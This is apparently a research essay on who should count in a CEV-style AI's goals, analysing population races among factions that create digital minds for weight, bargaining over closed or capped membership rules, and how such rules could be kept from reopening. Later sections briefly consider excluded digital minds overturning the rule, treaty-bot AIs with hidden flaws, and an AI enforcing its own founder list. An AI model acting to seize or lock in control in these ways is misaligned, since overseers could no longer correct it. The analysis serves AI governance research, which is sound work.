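Counting every sentient being equally could also leave human wishes with very little weight, even without a race. Critics on a forum pointed out that if ants are sentient, about 20 quadrillion of them would outnumber humans by more than two million to one. Designers could weight beings by their chance of being sentient and the strength of their interests, but factions would then try to make minds that carried the most weight per dollar.

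Shulman and Bostrom discuss two principles that also support inclusion. Both concern beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under *substrate non-discrimination*, such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on a computer and the other on a brain. Under *ontogeny non-discrimination*, they have the same status if they differ only in how they came into existence. A closed rule seems to conflict with this second principle. If a company made two identical minds a minute apart, one on each side of the cutoff date, only the first would count.

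### Could a closed list be fair?

Defenders of a closed list can accept both principles. These concern moral status, and Bostrom and Shulman say that beings with equal status need not be treated the same in every respect. A hospital might give a scarce treatment to a younger patient who would benefit more, and parents may have special duties to their own children. Bostrom and Shulman think the principles matter most for keeping digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste, but may need limits to make a shared society politically workable. One such limit is their exception for illegally mass-produced copies, which would have less political power.

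That exception is narrower than a closed list, which also excludes minds that nobody made for political reasons. The median estimate given earlier, based on demand, was 1.3 billion digital minds by 2050, many of them companions. If every mind counted equally, they would make up 14% of a base that included 8 billion humans. A companion could reasonably object to losing all influence because someone else might otherwise have started a race. But a faction could also sell companions built to share its values, and designers might not be able to tell these apart from the rest.

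Shulman and Bostrom test a rule for digital minds by asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans. Sharing one vote among duplicates passes this test, but giving no weight to anyone born after 2020 would probably fail. Defenders of closing membership to new minds therefore need to base their case on how quickly and cheaply factions could make loyal minds. If they appealed to a preference for humans instead, they would face Shulman and Bostrom's warning that people once used similar claims of privilege to justify oppressing other groups.

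Defenders can also argue that excluded minds do not need influence to be safe, because the members' wishes could lead the AI to protect them, as Arbital suggests. Moret sees the same problem here as with the chief executive, because the excluded would still depend on the members' goodwill. Defenders could reply that CEV follows people's wishes on reflection, so factory farming may be a poor guide to what the AI would do. But the executive's wishes might also change on reflection, and most people would not want to take that chance.

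A stronger reply is that designers could instruct the AI to prevent newcomers from suffering, and to keep them alive if they want to live, whatever the members prefer. This would address most of Moret's concern about suffering without rewarding factions for making more minds.

It would not satisfy someone who thinks that everyone an AI affects should have a say in what it does. Moret appeals to this idea, which political theorists call the *all-affected principle*. Giving newcomers a say also has a practical justification, because designers would otherwise have to write the protections before they knew what strange new minds might need, and minds without influence could not make the AI correct a mistake.

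Including newcomers would not remove this danger either. Moret acknowledges that an AI meant to care about digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. A proposal to include all sentient beings might also provoke opposition that leaves non-humans worse off than a more modest proposal would. Moret therefore concludes only that there are strong reasons for inclusion, which other considerations could outweigh.

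Protections could encourage a race if they gave new minds something to pass on. If the AI guaranteed every new mind an income to spend as it liked, a faction could make minds that donated their income to its cause. The AI could avoid this by guaranteeing only what a mind cannot give away, such as freedom from pain, and charging the makers for the computing power that keeps the mind alive.

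## Would a commitment to a closed or capped rule hold?

So far, we have assumed that the designers choose a membership rule and everyone has to follow it. But a faction that would do badly under a closed rule might refuse to cooperate with the project, or accept the rule and later try to reopen it. Either could happen even if the rule works perfectly while it lasts.

### What factions could gain while the rule lasts

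Suppose a closed rule gives a faction a fixed share s of the target. If the faction makes x new minds at a cost of c each, its payoff is:

payoff = V × s − c × x

Under a closed rule, a faction's share does not depend on x, so making minds for weight would only waste its money, whatever its rivals do. Under an open rule, a promise not to make such minds is much weaker. In the main example, a faction that broke this promise could raise its payoff from 0.50V to 0.88V. A capped rule gives factions a reason to fill the places it allows, but not to go further.

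Factions could still cheat by adding false entries to the list of founders. On a list of 8 billion, one false entry would be worth 62.5 times the cost of making a mind, as much as the first new mind would be worth under an open rule.

Winning over one of a rival's founders would be worth twice as much again, or $125,000 if a mind cost $1,000. Bostrom and Shulman think that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and that people could directly reprogram the goals of digital minds. They particularly worry about pressure to become extremely loyal to a faction. CEV should discount persuasion that relied on falsehoods, but it might not undo a direct change to what someone cares about.

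As one safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved versions of a digital mind approve or veto later changes to it. Designers could also extrapolate each digital founder from a copy saved on the cutoff date. Nobody can save a copy of a living human this way, so under a closed rule, factions might race to change existing minds instead of creating new ones.

### Which factions would accept a closed rule?

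Suppose faction A has 70% of the founders and faction B has 30%, but a mind costs B two thirds as much as it costs A. If founders are few compared with the minds the two factions could make, the earlier formula for unequal costs gives B 60% of the target in an open race. Each faction would spend 0.24V, leaving B with 0.36V and A with 0.16V.

| Outcome | Payoff, A | Payoff, B |
|---|---|---|
| Open race | 0.16V | 0.36V |
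| Closed, weight by headcount | 0.70V | 0.30V |
| Closed, B gets 40% | 0.60V | 0.40V |
| Closed, B gets 60% | 0.40V | 0.60V |

B would reject a closed rule based on headcount, because it expects to keep more by racing. But the race wastes 0.48V, so both factions would be better off with any closed rule that gave B between 36% and 84% of V. In general, a faction should accept a closed share if it is worth more than the faction's race payoff. The range of shares that both factions would accept is as wide as the fraction of V that the race would waste.

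If A and B divided the savings equally, each would gain 0.24V. B would get 60% of the weight and A would get 40%, the same shares as in the race, but without spending resources on it. However, each of B's founders would count 3.5 times as much as each of A's. Alternatively, they could use a headcount rule, which weights all founders equally, and have A compensate B. Under that rule, A gains 0.54V and B loses only 0.06V. Even 0.06V might be more than A owns, so A might have to promise B some of the resources that the AI would later control.

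A faction's refusal matters only if the faction can act on it, for example by building its own AI or withholding chips. But factions that can do this may be hard to satisfy if they have few founders and can create many minds. In the earlier example with limited budgets, the smaller, richer faction would get 12.5% of the target under a headcount rule but 74% in a race. If everything the two factions owned was worth 1% of V, the race could waste no more than that, so both would accept a closed rule only if it gave the richer faction between about 73% and 74%.

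Overconfidence can also prevent agreement. If A and B each expected to win 60% of the target in a race, each would demand a closed share of at least 36%, leaving plenty of room for a deal. If each expected to win 75%, each would demand at least 56%, and no division could satisfy both. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that trusted AI forecasts could correct such bias, which also leads rival countries into wars that turn out worse than either expected. But they think AI will probably be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them, because parties may still gain by threatening to walk away.

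An agreement would be easier to reach early. If B thought either faction was equally likely to end up able to make minds more cheaply, a race would be worth 0.26V to it on average, so it would accept a headcount rule that gave it 0.30V. Arbital gives a similar reason for settling on CEV before anyone knows the results, comparing this to two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass but agree to let evidence decide. But B might regret the agreement once it discovered its advantage. Arbital therefore suggests setting up commitment mechanisms, or checks and balances, while people still agree, so that whoever later builds the AI keeps to the plan.

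### When a tiny share is nearly enough

A faction that is easy to satisfy may accept much less than the share it would probably win in a race. Humans might get more than 90% of what they want from 0.01% of all resources. If digital minds got the other 99.99%, a total utilitarian would consider that split about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. Shulman and Bostrom recommend this compromise as a hedge against moral error, a way to respect different moral views, and a matter of practical politics.

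This compromise could hold even if both sides greatly overestimated their chances of winning a fight. If the winner of that fight would take everything, humans who got 90% of what they wanted from the deal would prefer it unless they thought they had more than a 90% chance of winning. Utilitarians would prefer it unless they put their own chance above 99.99%.

If 8 billion people shared the 0.01% equally, each would get 12.5 quadrillionths of all resources. In their later list of propositions, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a minimum of one quadrillionth per person. They also see a plausible but weaker case for giving present humanity a much larger share, such as 10%.

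The deal depends on one side needing very little. If both factions thought that twice the resources would be twice as good, the one that got 0.01% would have almost nothing, and they would again have to divide the weight as A and B did. The deal would also need to guarantee resources rather than weight, because under majority rule a group with 0.01% of the weight could get nothing. A membership rule cannot provide this guarantee by itself, so the designers would have to add it to the AI's goal.

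### Equal votes or a deal among the powerful?

The main argument for a Schelling point such as "everyone alive" is that factions might never agree if they bargained over every detail. But the Arbital commenter who doubted that any weighting was obvious enough thinks a rule meant to prevent conflict should give each individual enough influence to have no reason to defect. B rejected the headcount rule because it didn't meet this condition for factions.

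The commenter also doubts that enormous future wealth would end the dispute. It could satisfy people who want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for resources. The 99.99% compromise might therefore satisfy only the first group.

In a 2025 forum debate, a critic said they knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by giving everyone in the world equal weight. The critic expected a few powerful people, some of them representing whole nations, to negotiate an improvised division instead. A defender of equal votes for living humans argued that almost any reasonable division would be so much better than a fight for world domination that people should not quibble over the details. Complicated rules would be harder to agree on, and the need to audit the AI's instructions would favour simple ones.

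The defender also pointed out that many countries already come close to "one person, one vote". Another participant replied that liberal governments share power because their economies benefit from people's labour and ideas, and that this might not continue. Someone else warned against adding groups to the list of those the AI counts. Some people might join only if it counted animals, others only if it counted future generations, and others only if it counted their ancestors. There might then be no agreement, and the powerful would decide. Supporters of digital minds could cause the same problem.

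The example with A and B supports the critic if factions negotiate after their advantages become clear. However, negotiated shares create a new race to improve one's bargaining position. If A could make minds with as few resources as B, each would expect 0.25V from an open race, and dividing the savings equally would give A 50% of the target instead of 40%. A would therefore spend up to 0.10V to gain that ability, even if it never intended to make any minds. A headcount on a past date avoids this problem because no later investment can change it. Equal weights with a fixed transfer to B might preserve some of this advantage, but only if the factions settled the transfer before they could do much to influence it.

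### What if the rule might be reopened?

Suppose the factions have accepted a closed rule, but think there is a probability q that someone will reopen it and count all new minds equally. As with the earlier chance of inclusion, the expected prize shrinks to qV, so if founders are few, the factions spend:

total spending = (n − 1)/n × qV

With two factions and a 10% chance of reopening, they would spend 5% of V. In the main example, founders reduce this slightly.

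| Chance of reopening | New minds in total | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 2 billion | 0.002V |
| 10% | 42 billion | 0.04V |
| 50% | 242 billion | 0.24V |

The threshold is again 1.6%, and frequent reviews could easily push q above it. If a rule comes up for review ten times, with a 1% chance of reopening each time, the overall chance is almost 10%. For the overall chance to stay below 1.6%, the chance at each review could be at most about 0.16%.

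A rule that may not hold is still worth accepting if the factions would otherwise have raced, because reopening it only returns them to that race. B would expect (1 − q)sV from the rule holding and 0.36qV from the possible race. The total exceeds 0.36V whenever s is above 36%, so the risk of reopening makes an agreement less valuable but doesn't change which shares B should accept.

However, fear of reopening could become self-fulfilling. Suppose factions put q at 1% when there are no new minds, and add one percentage point for every billion that exist. With no new minds, nobody starts a race. But if people create a billion digital companions for ordinary reasons, q rises to 2%, and the two factions make about 2 billion minds in case they count. This raises q to about 4%, which makes it worthwhile to have about 12 billion. This continues until the rule is certain to reopen and the factions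 have made all 492 billion minds. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a rule that seems secure could fail suddenly.

### Who might reopen it?

The excluded minds might overturn the rule themselves. They would have no weight in the AI's goals, but they could run companies, write software or control weapons. Shulman and Bostrom say the practical problem is protecting humans and animals indefinitely when highly capable machines outnumber and outpace them. Speed makes this harder. If human societies had a revolution once a century, a society of minds running 1,000 times faster might have one every five weeks. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that human security requires extremely stable institutions. They add that groups with access to unclaimed resources in space could grow to dwarf everyone else, so existing arrangements on Earth would no longer reflect who held power.

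Sympathetic founders could also reopen the rule. Some might decide on reflection that excluding digital minds was unjust, and under CEV they could try to admit those minds. This would benefit factions that had made minds in advance, even if the founders favoured no faction.

A majority might instead want to narrow the base by removing a rival. This would not directly encourage factions to make minds, because new minds would still not count. But a minority would be less willing to accept the rule if it expected to lose its place later. If B were offered 60% of the weight but thought there was a 50% chance of expulsion, the offer would be worth 0.30V, less than the race is worth to B.

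Lebanon's fixed division of seats faced similar pressure as its population changed. A closed rule for an AI might have to last much longer, and populations could change much faster.

### How hard should the rule be to change?

Economists have studied which voting rules can survive attempts to amend them. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2000) describes a constitution that sets the number of votes needed for ordinary decisions and the number needed to change that requirement. The constitution is *self-stable* if no alternative to the requirement for ordinary decisions has enough supporters to replace it.

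One of the paper's examples of an unstable combination is California, where school bonds needed two thirds of the vote but voters could change this requirement by a simple majority. In 2000, 53.4% of them voted to lower it to 55%. Even a two-thirds requirement for amendments may be too weak. In another of the paper's examples, ordinary decisions need a majority, but 11 of the 16 voters, just enough for a two-thirds vote, would prefer to lower that threshold.

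Barberà and Jackson prove that a constitution is self-stable in every society they consider if it decides ordinary issues by majority and requires unanimity to change that rule. At least one voter always opposes raising the threshold for ordinary decisions, and at least one opposes lowering it, so neither change can pass.

Their model has a fixed set of voters, so it does not cover changes in membership. But the argument for unanimity is even simpler when factions divide a fixed total weight, because any change that gives one faction more takes weight from another. If every faction has to agree, no faction can lose weight without compensation. Unanimity would also let a single faction block an admission that everyone else considered just.

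A weaker rule can sometimes hold because the alternatives are worse. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) finds that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful groups prefer are unstable. For example, suppose faction A has 40% of the weight, B has 35% and C has 25%. A majority of the weight can expel a faction, and the remaining factions divide its weight in proportion to their own. Any two factions could expel the third, but the larger of the two would then have a majority and could expel the other. The smaller one therefore has reason to refuse, which can keep all three in place.

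A and B could expel C, raising their shares to 53% and 47%. But A would then have a majority and could expel B. If B foresees this, it will refuse to help expel C. For the same reason, C will refuse to help either of the others. All three therefore stay in, even though any two would gain from expelling the third if the expulsions ended there. If A started with 55%, it could expel the others without help.

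Acemoglu and colleagues also found that groups may resist a beneficial change because of what it could lead to later. All three factions might like to give a quarter of the weight to a population of companion minds. But if those minds sided with A, together they would have 55% of the weight and could expel B and C. B and C would have reason to reject the companions, however deserving they were, so the fear that keeps a closed rule in place could also prevent fair exceptions to it.

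At the other extreme, any single member might be able to admit newcomers, who could then admit others. *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) studies clubs of this kind. In one example, three founders have two rounds to admit any of 11 candidates. In each round, a founder gains about one point for every friend in the club and loses about one for every enemy. The founders have one, two and four friends among the candidates, but these friends would bring in people the founders dislike.

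At first, only the third founder benefits from admitting friends immediately, because four friends would bring in just three enemies. Once the third founder does so, most of those enemies are coming anyway, so the second founder loses less by admitting friends too. The same is then true of the first founder, and all 11 candidates get in.

| Founder | Payoff if everyone admits friends at once | Payoff if everyone waits until the last round |
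|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14 | −5 |
| 2 | −10 | −3 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 |

All three founders would be better off waiting, because the newcomers would have no chance to admit anyone. This matters for CEV, which could let its original members admit others. Designers who want to include some new minds without restarting the race could give those minds weight but no say over further admissions. They would also need to prevent any one faction from admitting minds by itself.

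### Could factions police each other?

In many repeated games, players cooperate because others can punish them later for cheating. An AI's designers may set its goal only once, so a faction that cheats just before the goal is set might never face punishment. The faction could also use its new influence to prevent retaliation.

Barberà and colleagues show how fragile such cooperation can be. In their example with three founders, waiting is an equilibrium only if the founders threaten to admit everyone, including shared enemies, when someone breaks the agreement. Carrying out the threat would hurt the founders too, so Barberà and colleagues doubt that people would always believe it.

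A faction's threat to match a cheating rival is more believable in a population race because matching would benefit that faction. But matching in time is difficult. Suppose A and B have equal numbers of founders, as in the main example, and have promised not to make minds under an open rule. If B secretly makes 55 billion minds and A finds out too late to respond, B gets 0.88V. If A finds out in time, both race and B gets about 0.25V. B would gain by cheating unless A had at least a 61% chance of finding out in time.

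A population race might leave little time to react. If copies could double in number every hour, one mind could become 55 billion in about a day and a half. Running that many minds, each the size of a small language model, would take about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2035, according to Shiller's moderate projection. The chips could be doing ordinary work until the final days, and counting them would not show what their owners planned to run next.

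Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to monitor all hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. The digital inspector they propose could make this monitoring less intrusive, but factions might still hide minds with cryptography. Hackers could also alter or replace digital founders while leaving the hardware intact, and inspectors might not be able to tell who was responsible.

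A closed rule with a past cutoff date needs much less inspection, because new minds add no weight and nobody has to count them. Inspectors mainly need to check that the list of founders is accurate, that nobody has tampered with the founders, and that the AI's goal uses the correct list. A capped rule is harder to enforce, since inspectors have to count new minds and may need to find out which faction made them.

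### Could AI enforce the rule?

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could build "treaty bots", AIs designed to enforce an agreement permanently. For many purposes, these would need at least human-level abilities. Two factions could build one together and make its workings clear to both, but this would fail if one side could hide a flaw the other couldn't detect. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it, but the less skilled side might not be able to build a good enough bot.

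A faction does not need complete trust to accept such a system. Suppose B thinks a hidden flaw would hand everything to A. If the agreement gives B 40% of the target, B should accept only if it thinks the chance of such a flaw is below 10%, because 90% of 0.40V is 0.36V, which is what B expects from a race. If the agreement gives B 60%, it could accept up to a 40% chance. A larger share for B can therefore compensate for some mistrust, but it reduces A's share by the same amount.

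Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to preserve a compromise between humans and machines, and that would design later generations to do the same. But someone has to choose the first generation's values. If the minds count toward the AI's goal, whoever makes them gains much of the influence that the closed rule was meant to deny makers. Even if the minds don't count, they are powerful enough to reopen the rule if they stop supporting it.

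Making minds that accept a lower status also raises an ethical objection. Shulman and Bostrom think it may be acceptable to protect humans as a minority that takes many resources to support, as societies already do with elderly people and white rhinos. They are less certain about engineering new minds to consent to this arrangement. Many people would object to designing human children this precisely, even for a good cause.

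The most secure option may be to have the AI enforce the rule itself. If the AI is powerful enough to prevent interference and its goal contains a permanent list of founders, factions cannot reopen the list by lobbying or threatening the designers. The rule then has to survive human politics only until the AI starts, and the sooner it starts, the fewer chances factions have to change the rule. But CEV was meant to be able to rewrite itself, so it would protect the list only if its designers limited that power or its members chose to keep the list.

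The designers could also undermine the rule while testing the AI, by changing the list and running the process again if they disliked the result. Arbital notes this temptation, but also that never checking the result could let a disastrous mistake through. It suggests that one person could look at the result and send back only "proceed" or "stop", which would make it harder for the designers to adjust the list until their preferred faction won.

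Arbital's proposed check has a similar safeguard, because the project's contributors can approve or reject the result but not edit it. The process also gives no weight to any hope that rejection would lead to something better. If the project fails and its designers start again, they would need to keep the original cutoff date, because a new one would admit every mind that factions had made in the meantime.

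### What would a stable rule require?

For the two factions in the main example, these conditions would probably be enough to prevent a race:

1. **Acceptance.** Every faction that could obstruct the project expects more from the closed rule than from a race, after allowing for the risk of cheating or expulsion.
2. **An early date.** The cutoff comes before factions have made qualifying minds or begun to expect a cutoff.
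3. **Protected membership.** Nobody can change weights or admit minds without every faction's consent, and inspectors can detect forged or altered founders.
4. **Little hope of reopening.** Factions think the total chance that new minds will ever count is below 1.6%.

A capped rule would also need a reliable way to count newcomers and to stop factions from splitting to claim more places. The acceptable chance of reopening the rule falls as V rises, so the most valuable AIs would need the strictest commitments.

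The last condition conflicts with the need to correct mistakes. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them. If designers discovered they had wrongly excluded some minds, a rule strong enough to stop the race might also stop them from giving those minds a say. They could reduce this conflict by keeping protections for new minds' welfare open to revision while fixing who has influence over everything else. But factions would have to believe that revising the protections would never become a way to gain more weight in the AI's goals.
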